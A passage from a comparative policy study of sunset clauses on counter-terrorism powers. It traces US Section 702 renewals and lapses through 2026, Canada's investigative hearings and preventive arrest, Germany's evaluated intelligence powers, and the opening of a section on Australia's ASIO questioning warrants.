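| 16 February 2008 (Protect America Act) | None in time | Lapse; Section 702 replaced the act in July 2008 |
| 31 December 2012 | Separate act | Unchanged renewal to 31 December 2017 |
| 31 December 2017 | Stopgap spending act | Unchanged renewal to 19 January 2018 |
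| 19 January 2018 | Separate act | Reform renewal to 31 December 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Defence authorization act | Unchanged renewal to 19 April 2024 |
| 19 April 2024 | Separate act | Lapse of a few hours, then reform renewal to 20 April 2026 |
| 20 April 2026 | Separate act | Unchanged renewal to 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | Separate act | Unchanged renewal to 12 June 2026 |
| 12 June 2026 | None in time | Lapse |

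### Why collection continued

Under the carry-over clause of the 2008 law, any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under Section 702 stays in effect until its own expiry date. In March 2026 the FISA court approved a new certification for one year. According to most accounts it ends on 17 March 2027, although Lee, questioning an official in July, said it ends at midnight on the 16th. The agencies could therefore continue the surveillance for about nine months after Congress let the statute expire. Raskin cited this in the June debate as a reason members could safely vote no.

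The PATRIOT Act's carry-over clause may keep expired powers usable for decades in old investigations. The Section 702 clause sets a final date for collection but allows the programme to run at full scale until then.

The main uncertainty was whether companies would keep cooperating. In April some telecommunications carriers had indicated they might stop taking part if the law lapsed, for fear of lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). Crawford raised the same risk in June and warned that the database would become more outdated each day the lapse continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that companies could refuse. The carry-over clause also preserves their protection from lawsuits, and the FISA court can still order them to comply and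 hold them in contempt, as the 2008 ruling on the Protect America Act suggests. A company that had received no directive by 12 June might have a better argument for refusing, since the clause refers to directives already issued.

In November Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter, relays his testimony from a report in The Intercept. The admission is credible because Clayton was asking Congress to renew the section and had reason to stress the damage. He argued that Congress still had to act soon, before companies began refusing to cooperate.

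Once the certification expires, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly prepare hundreds of thousands of applications, and many current targets would probably not meet the probable cause standard. A narrow exception lets the Attorney General approve surveillance without a court order for up to a year, mainly on lines that only foreign powers use.

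The president might also try to act without Congress. On 6 June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to find other ways to watch the same targets and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance. Such an order could replace part of the expired power, though a court might reject it.

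### The attempt to renew after the elections

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with control starting in January 2027. Supporters of Section 702 in both parties then tried to renew it in the final weeks of the old Congress. The Attorney General, the CIA director and Clayton asked for this in a joint letter, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Himes, who was about to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to "take the win that's on the table". He expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

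The plan was to add the renewal to the annual defence authorization act, as Congress had done in 2023. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said there was no time to debate it separately. Senator Mark Warner, Himes's counterpart in the Senate, agreed that it could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter of 12 November in which 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to attach the renewal to the defence act. The groups wanted a separate debate and a vote on warrants, and both were more likely in the new Congress.

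For once, delay helped the opponents of an unchanged renewal. Section 702 had already expired, but collection was secure until March, and the next Congress would probably offer them better terms. Senator Ron Wyden, who had warned about secret surveillance in 2011, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass before January, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed adding one to the defence bill.

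On 2 December negotiators were still working on that bill and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. As of 4 December Congress had not renewed Section 702. The House was due to sit until 17 December and the Senate until 18 December. If they leave without renewing it, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certification expires.

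## Canada: investigative hearings and preventive arrest, 2001 to 2019

Canada's Parliament has never extended either of the two powers it made temporary in 2001, whereas the U.S. Congress renewed its temporary surveillance powers at most of their deadlines. The Canadian powers lapsed at every deadline, but Parliament later revived both with a new law and then revived one of them again.

The Liberal government's original bill, introduced in October 2001, had no expiry date for either power. The government added the sunset clause only after hearing serious concerns in committee.

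### What the two powers allowed

An investigative hearing let the authorities question someone in front of a judge. With the Attorney General's consent, an officer investigating a terrorism offence could ask a judge to order a person to attend, answer questions and bring documents or other objects. The person could have a lawyer but could not refuse to answer for fear of self-incrimination. Prosecutors could not use the answers, or evidence derived from them, against that person, except in a prosecution for perjury or giving contradictory testimony.

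Supporters compared the hearings to coroners' inquests and American grand juries. Critics replied that witnesses in Canada normally have no legal duty to help the police investigate. The Canadian Bar Association made that argument before the Supreme Court, according to its *Investigative Hearings* (2026).

Preventive arrest is the popular name for the Criminal Code's recognizance with conditions, a formal promise to a court to obey restrictions such as a curfew or a travel ban. An officer first needed reasonable grounds to believe that terrorist activity would happen, and reasonable grounds to suspect that arresting a particular person, or placing conditions on them, was necessary to prevent it. That person did not have to be the main plotter. Department of Justice Canada's *Annual Report by the Attorney General of Canada Concerning Recognizance with Conditions* explains that the power could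 apply to anyone connected "in some way" to a terrorist activity in the near future.

The officer usually needed the Attorney General's consent before going to a judge, who could summon the person. In an emergency, the police could arrest the person first, without a warrant. They had to bring the person before a judge within 24 hours, or as soon as possible if no judge was available, and the judge could adjourn the case for another 48 hours. The police could therefore hold someone for about three days without a charge. At the full hearing, the judge could impose conditions for up to a year. If the person refused to accept them, the judge could order up to a year in prison.

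### The Air India order

The authorities tried only once to hold an investigative hearing. In 2003, two men were on trial over the 1985 bombing of Air India Flight 182, which killed 329 people. Prosecutors wanted to question a potential witness who was not a suspect, and in May a judge ordered a hearing. The order kept the hearing secret from the press, the public and the two defendants, whose lawyers found out by chance.

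The witness challenged the law, arguing that it violated the right to silence and made judges take part in a police investigation. In June 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the challenge by six votes to three in *Application under s. 83.28 of the Criminal Code (Re)*. The majority reasoned that the judge at a hearing still had to act as a judge and protect the witness's rights. It also held that the power covered offences committed before 2001, because the new law changed only procedure.

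The court also narrowed the power, in rulings made more than two years before the expiry date. Parliament had barred the use of witnesses' answers against them in criminal cases. The majority required judges to extend that protection to deportation and extradition proceedings, which a foreign witness might also face. In a companion case brought by the *Vancouver Sun*, the court ruled that the hearings should normally be open to the public.

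The hearing never took place. Sue Barnes, a Liberal member of Parliament, later told the Commons that the trial had ended before the Supreme Court ruled. That cannot be the reason, because the trial judge did not give his verdict until March 2005.

The police did not use preventive arrest at all. After five years, the two powers had produced one order, no testimony and no arrests.

### The vote of February 2007

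By the time the deadline approached, the Liberals were in opposition. Stephen Harper's Conservatives had formed a minority government in early 2006, so they needed votes from another party to extend the powers.

They had some reason to expect Liberal support. A Commons subcommittee had studied both powers in an interim report, *Review of the Anti-terrorism Act Investigative Hearings and Recognizance with Conditions* (October 2006). The subcommittee's majority of Liberals and Conservatives wanted to extend the powers to the end of 2011 with changes. One change would have limited investigative hearings to preventing future attacks, which would have ruled out their use in the Air India case. A majority of the Senate committee reviewing the act also supported an extension.

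The government instead asked to extend the powers for three years without changes. Opening the debate for the government, Rob Moore said the resolution was "necessarily" limited to whether the powers should continue (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #107 of the 39th Parliament, 1st session*). Members could not amend it, and they could not keep one power and drop the other because the 2001 clause treated them as a package.

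Barnes complained that the motion contained none of the subcommittee's ten recommendations and that the government had not introduced a separate bill to carry them out. Her colleague Omar Alghabra went further, calling the five years a trial period and saying it had shown that the powers were unnecessary. Moore had already rejected that reasoning in his opening speech, comparing it to getting rid of a fire extinguisher because there has never been a fire.

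The comparison is partly fair, since a power meant for rare emergencies may go unused for years. But Moore also cited an alleged terrorist plot in Toronto as proof of the danger, and Joe Comartin of the New Democratic Party (NDP) pointed out that the police had used neither power in that case. They had been able to arrest 17 or 18 people under ordinary criminal law.

On 27 February the Commons defeated the motion by 159 votes to 124, with the Bloc Québécois, the NDP and most Liberals opposed. IRPP describes a bitter debate in which government members accused their opponents of being soft on terrorism. It also says the Liberals were divided, and that some who had promoted the powers in office still wanted to keep them. According to openparliament.ca, fourteen Liberals, not counting the Speaker, missed the vote, including the former prime minister Paul Martin and his justice minister, Irwin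 Cotler. Even if all fourteen had voted for the extension, it would have lost by 159 to 138.

The ban on amendments probably contributed to the defeat. It makes renewal easy for a majority government, which can extend the powers without negotiating over safeguards. A minority government has to negotiate, and under the ban it can offer only a different length of extension. Liberals who agreed with the subcommittee could not vote for its version. The government could have introduced a bill with the changes alongside the motion, and had about four months after the interim report to prepare one. Such a bill might not have been enough, because Barnes and Alghabra both argued that existing criminal law already gave the police the powers they needed.

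Parliament had given terrorism peace bonds no expiry date, so they stayed in force after both of these powers lapsed. Under a peace bond, a judge can place conditions on someone who may commit a terrorism offence, and the police can detain that person under a warrant while the judge decides. IRPP observes that members seem to have paid little attention to peace bonds in the debate.

### Revival in 2013 and wider powers in 2015

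Harper's government introduced bills to restore the two powers in October 2007, March 2009 and April 2010. The first passed the Senate, but all three died before passing both houses. The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011 and introduced a fourth bill in the Senate in February 2012 (Bird and Valiquet, *Legislative Summary of Bill S-7*, 2012). Parliament passed it as the Combating Terrorism Act in April 2013, and the powers returned that July.

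The Government of Canada's *Strengthening counter terrorism legislation* (2013) describes this as a revival "with additional safeguards". The new sunset clause changed "and" to "or" in the list of sections, so a future resolution could extend one power without the other, though members still could not amend the resolution. The clause called for a committee to review the powers and recommend whether to extend them, but did not require it to finish before the deadline.

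The new deadline was the fifteenth sitting day after five years had passed. Well before then, Parliament made preventive arrest easier to use through the Anti-terrorism Act, 2015, passed eight months after attackers killed two soldiers in separate incidents in October 2014. An officer now had to believe only that a terrorist activity *may* happen, and to suspect only that arrest or conditions were *likely* to prevent it. Judges could also adjourn a case three times instead of once, for up to 48 hours each time, which together with the first 24 hours allowed about seven days of detention. To keep someone in custody during the second and third adjournments, the police had to show that they were investigating diligently.

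The 2015 act did not change the expiry date. A sunset clause does not stop a legislature from widening a power before it expires.

### The second lapse and the National Security Act, 2017

The Liberals returned to government in late 2015 and promised to repeal the "problematic elements" of that year's act. In June 2017 they introduced a bill that would repeal investigative hearings and tighten preventive arrest. The bill was still in the Senate when both powers lapsed on 25 October 2018.

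The government knew the power was due to expire. Earlier that year, members had worded an amendment to another criminal justice bill to allow for the expiry of preventive arrest in October, according to a note on openparliament.ca. A resolution could have kept the power in force, and the Liberals had enough votes in the Commons to approve one, but it would have extended the 2015 thresholds, one of which the government was trying to raise. The police had never used the power, so ministers could also expect a gap to do little harm.

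The National Security Act, 2017 became law on 21 June 2019, despite the year in its title. It brought back preventive arrest under section 83.3 of the Criminal Code after a gap of almost eight months, and gave it a new expiry date. It also repealed sections 83.28 and 83.29, which had governed investigative hearings.

The 2019 act only partly reversed the changes of 2015. The RCMP's *Annual Report of the Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* confirms that arrest or conditions again had to be "necessary to prevent" a terrorist activity. The word "may" in the other test and the extra adjournments both remained. The restored power was therefore narrower than the one that lapsed in 2018 but wider than the original.

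| Version | Required belief about a terrorist activity | Required suspicion about arrest or conditions | Usual maximum detention before the full hearing | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | It will happen | Necessary to prevent it | 3 days | Lapsed 1 March 2007 |
| 2013 | It will happen | Necessary to prevent it | 3 days | Amended in 2015 |
| 2015 | It may happen | Likely to prevent it | 7 days | Lapsed 25 October 2018 |
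| 2019 | It may happen | Necessary to prevent it | 7 days | Lapsed 21 June 2024 |

### The third deadline

The 2019 clause was meant to prevent another late review. The power would end exactly five years after the act became law, and a parliamentary committee had to report at least a year before then, leaving the government time to seek an extension.

No committee began a review. The clause gave the task to any committee that either house, or both, "may" designate, so no particular committee had a duty to start. The government did not propose a resolution either, and preventive arrest lapsed for the third time on 21 June 2024.

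In his report for the year to July 2023, the public safety minister suggested that the missing review had made an extension impossible. But the clause, as the Government of Canada publishes it, required a review and still let the two houses extend the power by resolution whether or not a committee had reported. The minister also wrote that he looked forward to Parliament's review, although the deadline for it fell before the end of the period his report covered.

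The Department of Justice Canada confirmed after the lapse that no one had used the power. The Attorney General still considered it an important tool, but the government can no longer restore it by resolution and would have to amend the Criminal Code. No one appears to have introduced a bill to do so.

### Whether the powers really expired

Investigative hearings lapsed in 2018, Parliament repealed them in 2019, and no later law has brought them back. This counts as a lasting expiry under the definition used here, but the sunset clause was only partly responsible. The government had proposed the repeal sixteen months before the deadline and would probably have ended the hearings in 2019 anyway, so the expiry date brought the end forward by about eight months.

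The sunset clause made a much larger difference in 2007. The government wanted to keep both powers, but its opponents ended them by defeating one motion to extend them. Without an expiry date, the opponents would have had to pass a repeal bill through both houses. The powers stayed lapsed for six years, until a majority government restored them.

Preventive arrest is harder to classify. It is best counted as two lapses that ended in revival, followed by a third that has lasted so far. The third lapse is about two and a half years old and may prove permanent, but the first lasted more than twice as long before Parliament revived the power. Since 2001, the power has been in force for about fifteen and a half of twenty-five years.

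Peace bonds make it harder to say whether an equivalent has replaced preventive arrest. Both powers allow a judge to restrict someone who faces no criminal charge. But a peace bond requires reasonable grounds to fear that the person may commit a terrorism offence, while preventive arrest could also be used against someone peripheral to another person's plot. It also let the police arrest that person without a warrant. Peace bonds were available long before 2024, so Parliament did not create them to replace preventive arrest.

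Terrorism peace bonds help explain why the lapse has changed so little. In April 2025 police arrested an Ontario man who had allegedly tried to leave Canada to join a terrorist group, according to the RCMP's *Man arrested under terrorism peace bond provisions* (2025). The Canadian Press's *Quebec City-area man arrested in terrorism investigation, released with conditions* (2026) reported a similar arrest in May 2026, over TikTok posts supporting Islamic State. In October police sought a peace bond against a 17-year-old in Alberta, according to the Western Standard's *Alberta teen arrested following RCMP investigation into online ISIS communications*.

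A reader of the Criminal Code could easily miss that preventive arrest has lapsed. In June 2026 the Government of Canada was still publishing section 83.3 in full, with no notice in the section that it had expired. Judges using the power could forbid a person to possess firearms and ammunition, and in 2023 Parliament passed an amendment that added firearm parts. The amendment took effect on 1 September 2024, ten weeks after the power had lapsed.

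## Germany: counter-terrorism powers extended after official evaluations, 2002 to 2020

Officials and researchers evaluated the German intelligence services' temporary counter-terrorism powers four times between 2005 and 2020. Parliament extended the powers after each of the first three evaluations and made them permanent after the fourth. Germany carried out every review, whereas in Canada preventive arrest lapsed in 2024 without the parliamentary review that the law called for.

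The powers came from the Terrorismusbekämpfungsgesetz, or Counter-Terrorism Act, of 9 January 2002, which a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens began drafting immediately after the 11 September attacks. The act made more than 200 changes to German law, in areas from passports to immigration. Only some of them had an expiry date, chiefly the new powers of the intelligence services. On 11 January 2007, the laws governing those services were due to return to their wording of 31 December 2001, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2017). Article 22 of the act also required an evaluation before that date.

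The German government put an expiry date in its own bill to make sure the evaluation happened, whereas in the United States and Canada, legislators had pressed their governments to accept expiry dates.

### What the services could demand

The domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, gained the most powers. It could ask banks about accounts and transfers, airlines about passengers and their journeys, and postal companies about names, addresses and post office boxes. Telephone and internet companies had to provide connection data, such as who called whom, when and from where, but not what people said. The foreign intelligence service gained the bank and telecommunications powers, and the military counter-intelligence service gained only the telecommunications powers.

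The services could also use an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and transmit the unique number of their SIM card. A service had to know the number of a suspect's phone before it could apply to tap it, and suspects often used phones that the authorities could not trace to them. The device solved that problem, but it also picked up the phones of everyone else in range.

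A service needed facts pointing to a serious danger before it could question a bank or an airline. To obtain postal or telecommunications data or use an IMSI catcher, it needed evidence that someone was planning or had committed one of a list of serious crimes, the same standard as for opening letters or tapping phones.

The head of the service, or a deputy, had to apply in writing to the interior ministry or, for the foreign intelligence service, to the Chancellery. The G10 Commission, a small supervisory body named after the constitution's article on private communications, then checked each order and could cancel it. Except in urgent cases, the Commission checked the order before the service acted.

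### The evaluation of 2005

Germany's federal government wrote the first evaluation itself (Bundesregierung, 2005). It counted the orders up to the end of 2004 and added short, anonymous descriptions of cases. A day later, the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services published a second account, the *Zusammenfassender Bericht gemäß § 8 Abs. 10, § 9 Abs. 4* (Bundestag, 2005). The panel's nine members came from government and opposition parties, but they relied heavily on half-yearly reports from the interior ministry and the Chancellery, the two offices that approved the orders.

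The services obtained 121 orders in three years. The interior ministry refused two applications and the G10 Commission refused one. The orders affected 157 people, including 28 internet users whom the domestic service asked about in a single request.

| Power | Orders, 2002–2004 | Government's advice in 2005 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications data | 64 | Keep | Permanent in 2020 |
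| Bank data | 32 | Keep, and consider a central search for accounts | Central search added in 2011; permanent in 2020 |
| IMSI catcher | 22 | Keep | Permanent in 2020 |
| Airline data | 3 | Keep | Extended to booking systems in 2011; permanent in 2020 |
| Postal data | 0 | Consider dropping | Dropped in 2011 |
| Bugging homes to protect undercover staff | 0 | Keep | Dropped in 2011 |

The government and the panel both took the low numbers as a sign of restraint. The panel acknowledged that so few cases allowed only a limited statistical evaluation, but concluded that the services had used the powers sparingly and with care. It added that the services might still need the airline and postal powers, even though they had hardly used them.

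The government also gave a different explanation for the low numbers, reporting that the services used the powers less because applications took between twelve working days and several weeks. It therefore suggested simpler procedures for the less intrusive requests. If the procedure held the services back, the low numbers are weak evidence of how restrained they would be without it.

An unused power could also be kept in case it was needed later. The services had never bugged a home to protect their own staff, and the government admitted that experience had not confirmed the need for the power. It still recommended keeping the power, because past incidents had prompted the rule and similar ones might occur. This is the fire extinguisher argument from the Canadian debate, and it can justify keeping almost any power, however rarely it is used.

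Postal data was the exception. The standard for requesting it was the same as for opening letters, so a service that met it had little reason to ask only for the details on the envelope. The government expected no future need for the power either, and wrote that parliament could consider dropping it.

The evidence of success was limited. The domestic service carried out 19 operations with IMSI catchers, and three revealed a phone it had not known about. In the other 16, it found that the target used only known phones or none at all. The government counted those as useful too, because they removed a suspicion. That is reasonable for a single investigation, but if the power itself is judged this way, almost no result would count as failure.

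The government also pointed out that no court had overturned an order. Few of the people affected could have gone to court, because they did not know about the requests. The G10 Commission had considered 43 completed cases and decided to inform the people affected in three.

The government held that the act obliged banks to answer, but the federal data protection commissioner disagreed. No bank had refused, so the dispute had caused no trouble in practice.

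*Die Evaluation als Bürgerrechtsfrage*, from the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, dismisses the evaluation as an alibi. The act had set no criteria for the evaluation and named no body to carry it out. The group's complaint that the evaluators never mentioned what individual powers had contributed to fighting terrorism goes too far, given the cases in the government's report. But the government did not show that the services needed the new powers, because it did not examine whether they could have obtained the same information in other ways.

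### The wider powers of 2007

By the time parliament decided, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) governed with the SPD, and the Greens were in opposition. In July 2006 the interior ministry called the powers successful in *Informationen zum Terrorismusbekämpfungsergänzungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2006). As an example, it cited the discovery of Hamas's funding network in Europe, which it said resulted in a ban on Al-Aqsa, an association that collected donations.

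The ministry overstated the role of bank data in the ban on Al-Aqsa. The government banned Al-Aqsa in the summer of 2002, around the time the domestic intelligence service obtained its first bank orders, so the data can hardly have led to the ban. The 2005 evaluation described the data only as relevant to the legal proceedings over the ban, and as useful for preparing measures after a court upheld it in December 2004.

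The Terrorismusbekämpfungsergänzungsgesetz, a supplementary counter-terrorism act dated 5 January 2007, extended the powers for five years. It kept the postal power that the government had considered dropping and let the services use their powers against domestic extremists who incited hatred or violence. The original law had covered only espionage, violence that endangered Germany's foreign interests, and hostility between peoples.

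The act also lowered the threshold for obtaining connection data, gave the foreign and military services further powers to request information, and simplified the approval procedures. Requests to banks and airlines no longer had to go to the G10 Commission. The government said this matched the safeguards to the seriousness of each intrusion. Its evaluation had recommended that, so in this case the evaluation influenced the law by giving the government reasons to loosen it.

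The 2007 act renewed the powers with changes, but on balance it was not a reform renewal. The Greens, who had helped to pass the original law, now wanted more protection for the people affected. Their motions, listed in the Bundestag's committee report of 29 November 2006, called for better evaluation, stronger legal remedies and continued time limits. They did get another time limit and another evaluation.

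### A secret evaluation and the reforms of 2011

The second evaluation was supposed to be more independent. In 2010, opposition members challenged the government over its record in a question that the Bundestag published along with the government's answer. They noted that the government described only two earlier reviews as external, and that both were European reviews by officials from other countries. They argued that these were not independent scientific assessments, and that nobody could judge the results while they remained secret. In the part of its answer about deadlines, the government named three security laws with evaluation clauses. The evaluation of the 2007 act was due by 9 January 2012.

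The interior ministry had used a consultancy, Rambøll, for its evaluation, and the report was secret. According to the Humanistische Union, the justice ministry then pressed for a separate constitutional assessment. In late 2010 the interior ministry commissioned it from Heinrich Amadeus Wolff, a law professor, who had barely two months to complete it.

Wolff found the consultancy's report "one-sided". It described the burden on the people affected only in general terms and put the interests of the security agencies first. He thought that even together with his own opinion, the report could only partly meet the requirements of a serious evaluation. He still recommended keeping most of the powers. A lawyer can find a power constitutional without knowing whether it works, so these positions are compatible, although the Humanistische Union treats them as a contradiction. Before extending the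 powers, Parliament needed to know both whether they were constitutional and whether they worked.

The Humanistische Union's *Etikettenschwindel, Unschärfen und kreative Gesetzesanwendung* (2011) found the same bias in the interior minister's final report. Every new power appeared useful to the agencies, and many seemed worth expanding, but the report hardly discussed how the terrorist threat had changed.

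The outcome in 2011 was better for civil liberties than the evaluation would suggest. The CDU/CSU now governed with the Free Democrats, a liberal party whose justice minister, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, had resigned from the same post in the 1990s over the bugging of homes. The Humanistische Union's *Eckpunkte zu Verlängerung und Reform der Anti-Terror-Gesetzgebung* contains the coalition's agreement, which raised the factual threshold for requests to banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, returned control over bank and airline requests to the G10 Commission, and limited the extension to four years.

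The resulting law of 7 December 2011 dropped two unused powers, the postal power and the power to bug homes to protect undercover staff. In 2005 the government had judged one of them unnecessary and wanted to keep the other, but both lasted until their second term expired.

The same law widened two other powers by letting the domestic service query the central booking systems that many airlines share and ask the federal tax office which banks a person used. The second change solved a problem the government had raised in 2005, that the service could not pursue some leads because it did not know which of Germany's about 3,000 banks to ask. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetzes* (2011) presented the bill as a response to the evaluation's findings on legal protection, oversight and effectiveness. The law still counts as a reform renewal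 because it narrowed several powers and restored a safeguard.

The Greens, then in opposition, had also asked for common criteria for evaluating all security laws and for guarantees of the evaluators' independence, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2011). Australia had by then created a permanent independent monitor for such laws, but Germany continued to commission a new evaluation before each deadline.

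### The Speyer institute and the end of the time limits

For the third evaluation, the interior ministry chose the FÖV, an academic institute in Speyer that studies the effects of legislation. According to the institute's *Evaluation of counter terrorism regulations*, the researchers had to consider how often and how severely the powers restricted people's rights, and how effective the rules were. The Bundestag had to approve the choice of evaluator. Although the interior ministry still placed the contract, this was a clear improvement on 2005, when the government judged powers that its own ministries had approved in each case.

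The institute delivered its report in April 2015. In its response, included in the Bundestag's *Evaluation nach Artikel 9 des Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetzes*, the government agreed with the researchers that the services had used the powers responsibly and selectively and had gained important information.

In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verlängerung der Befristung von Vorschriften nach den Terrorismusbekämpfungsgesetzen* (2015), the German government declared that the rules had proved themselves, but it asked for another temporary extension instead of making the powers permanent. The Bundestag approved the bill with one amendment on 5 November 2015. The law extended the powers for five years, to January 2021, and left them largely unchanged.

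The Speyer institute also carried out the fourth evaluation. Its director, Jan Ziekow, testified about it at a parliamentary hearing on 2 November 2020 (Ziekow 2020, *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat des Deutschen Bundestages*). This time the governing parties, again the CDU/CSU and the SPD, wanted to remove the time limits. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2020) lists "none" under the standard heading for alternatives, although another temporary extension was an obvious alternative and parliament had already approved three.

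The sponsors argued that international and right-wing terrorism required permanent powers, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2020). In February of that year a racist gunman had killed nine people in Hanau. At the hearing, Peter, vice-president of the federal criminal police, described the threat as more acute than ever because attackers now often used simple means that made their plans harder to detect (*Eingangsstatement*, 2020). This is a reason the services might need some powers indefinitely, but it does not explain why parliament should stop reconsidering these particular ones.

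Other witnesses criticized the evaluations. The *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2020), a statement to the committee, argued that these laws had never been seriously evaluated. It said a serious evaluation would have considered the powers alongside all the other security measures and described their combined effect on people's rights. The Speyer researchers had instead assessed the powers one at a time, as their assignment required.

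The Humanistische Union's *Neues Anti-Terror-Gesetz schafft unkontrollierbare Befugnisse für Geheimdienste* (2020) argued that parliament had originally accepted the law only because of the time limit and the promised evaluation. It also accused the interior ministry of evaluating itself, which by 2020 was only partly true, since outside researchers had done the work. But hiring outsiders did not remove a weakness described in the policy brief *Anti-Terror-Gesetzgebung in Deutschland* (2021), which observes that official evaluations left the security agencies to judge effectiveness and concentrated on how, and how often, the agencies used the laws. The evaluators usually confirmed the laws.

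Parliament had little time to consider these objections. The sponsors' bill was dated 27 October, the hearing took place on 2 November, and the committee reported the next day. On the evening of the hearing, an Islamic State supporter shot four people dead in Vienna. The Bundestag adopted the bill without changes on 5 November, and on 27 November the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, decided not to seek negotiations over it. The powers, which had been temporary for almost nineteen years, then had about six weeks left to run.

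### Counting all surveillance powers together

Critics had long wanted parliament to consider surveillance as a whole, a proposal that became known as the Überwachungsgesamtrechnung, or overall surveillance account. Legal scholars took the idea from a 2010 ruling on the storage of telephone data, in which the Federal Constitutional Court told lawmakers to consider existing data collections before adding new ones. According to heise online's *Monitoring*, the court has repeatedly warned against seamless surveillance even of people suspected of serious crimes.

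Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, had called for a pause in new security laws while independent researchers examined the existing ones. He was among the experts at a hearing on the overall account in February 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 121. Sitzung* (2021). The temporary powers had become permanent two months earlier.

In January 2024 the interior and justice ministries commissioned the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to prepare the account. Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) reports the first results. The researchers reviewed more than 3,200 provisions that authorize surveillance, rated most of the intrusions moderately severe, and found that the authorities needed to keep much better records of what they did. An online version launched in May 2026 covers 5,256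 powers, according to Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency*.

*How to Design a Surveillance Barometer* explains that people debating new powers usually know little or nothing about how often the authorities use the existing ones. The powers of 2002 were better documented than most because Parliament intended to evaluate them and required yearly figures from the start. An expiry date can therefore give lawmakers better information even if they never let a power expire.

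### What the Constitutional Court changed

The Federal Constitutional Court imposed limits that the evaluations had not. On 27 May 2020 it held that the rules on subscriber data set the thresholds for access too low. These rules let police and intelligence services find out who was behind a telephone number or an internet address. They were permanent and separate from the temporary powers of 2002, but the court set a deadline, allowing the authorities to use them under restrictions until the end of 2021 at the latest.

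Parliament could not meet that deadline with a simple extension, because it had to correct the faults or lose the powers. By contrast, it could move the expiry dates in the security laws whenever a majority agreed. The Bundestag passed new rules on 28 January 2021, but its *Beschlussempfehlung des Vermittlungsausschusses* (2021) shows that the two houses were still negotiating over them in March.

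In April 2022, in a ruling more closely related to the 2002 powers, the court found large parts of Bavaria's law on its domestic intelligence service unconstitutional. Among other things, it objected that the service could locate mobile phones to track a person's movements over a long period without meeting a sufficiently strict threshold. The wording of this power closely resembled that of the federal power to use IMSI catchers, which the Bundestag had made permanent in November 2020.

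## Australia: ASIO questioning and detention powers, 2003 to 2026

Australia's Parliament has extended a temporary questioning power seven times since 2003. The power lets the domestic intelligence agency, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), force people to answer questions even if nobody suspects them of an offence. Until 2020, ASIO could also seek a warrant to detain them. Unlike Germany, Australia has a permanent monitor for such laws, and in 2012 the monitor recommended abolishing the detention power. Parliament abolished it in 2020, in a law that also widened the questioning power.

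### The bill of 2002 and the three-year limit

John Howard's government introduced a bill containing the first version of the powers in March 2002. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) reports that the bill would have applied to children as young as ten and barred detainees from contacting friends or family. ASIO could have held people indefinitely through successive two-day periods of detention.

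The parliamentary committee that oversaw the intelligence agencies received more than 150 submissions against the bill and called it the most controversial bill it had ever reviewed. The committee made 15 recommendations, and the government accepted 10 in full. But an all-night sitting in December 2002 failed to produce an agreement, and the government set the bill aside.

The government introduced an amended bill in March 2003. Ministers still thought an expiry date inappropriate, but they accepted a three-year limit to win the votes of the Labor opposition. Labor's leader, Simon Crean, described the three years as a "test run". Parliament passed the law in June 2003, with an expiry date of 23 July 2006 and a committee review before then.

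The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 3, 2025-26* (2025) points out that the Howard government wanted the powers to be permanent. But Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, said in 2025 that they "were never intended to be permanent".

### How the warrants worked

Under the 2003 law, ASIO could seek a questioning warrant to collect intelligence about terrorism. The Attorney-General first had to be satisfied that other ways of getting the intelligence would be ineffective (the "last resort" test). An independent authority then issued the warrant. The person named in the warrant had to appear before a "prescribed authority", usually a former judge, who supervised ASIO's questioning. The minimum age for questioning was 16. With a detention warrant, the authorities could also hold the person for up to seven days.

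A person being questioned still cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate them, although prosecutors cannot use the answer against them in a criminal trial, except for offences connected with the questioning itself. Anyone who refuses to answer or gives a false answer can still be imprisoned for up to five years.

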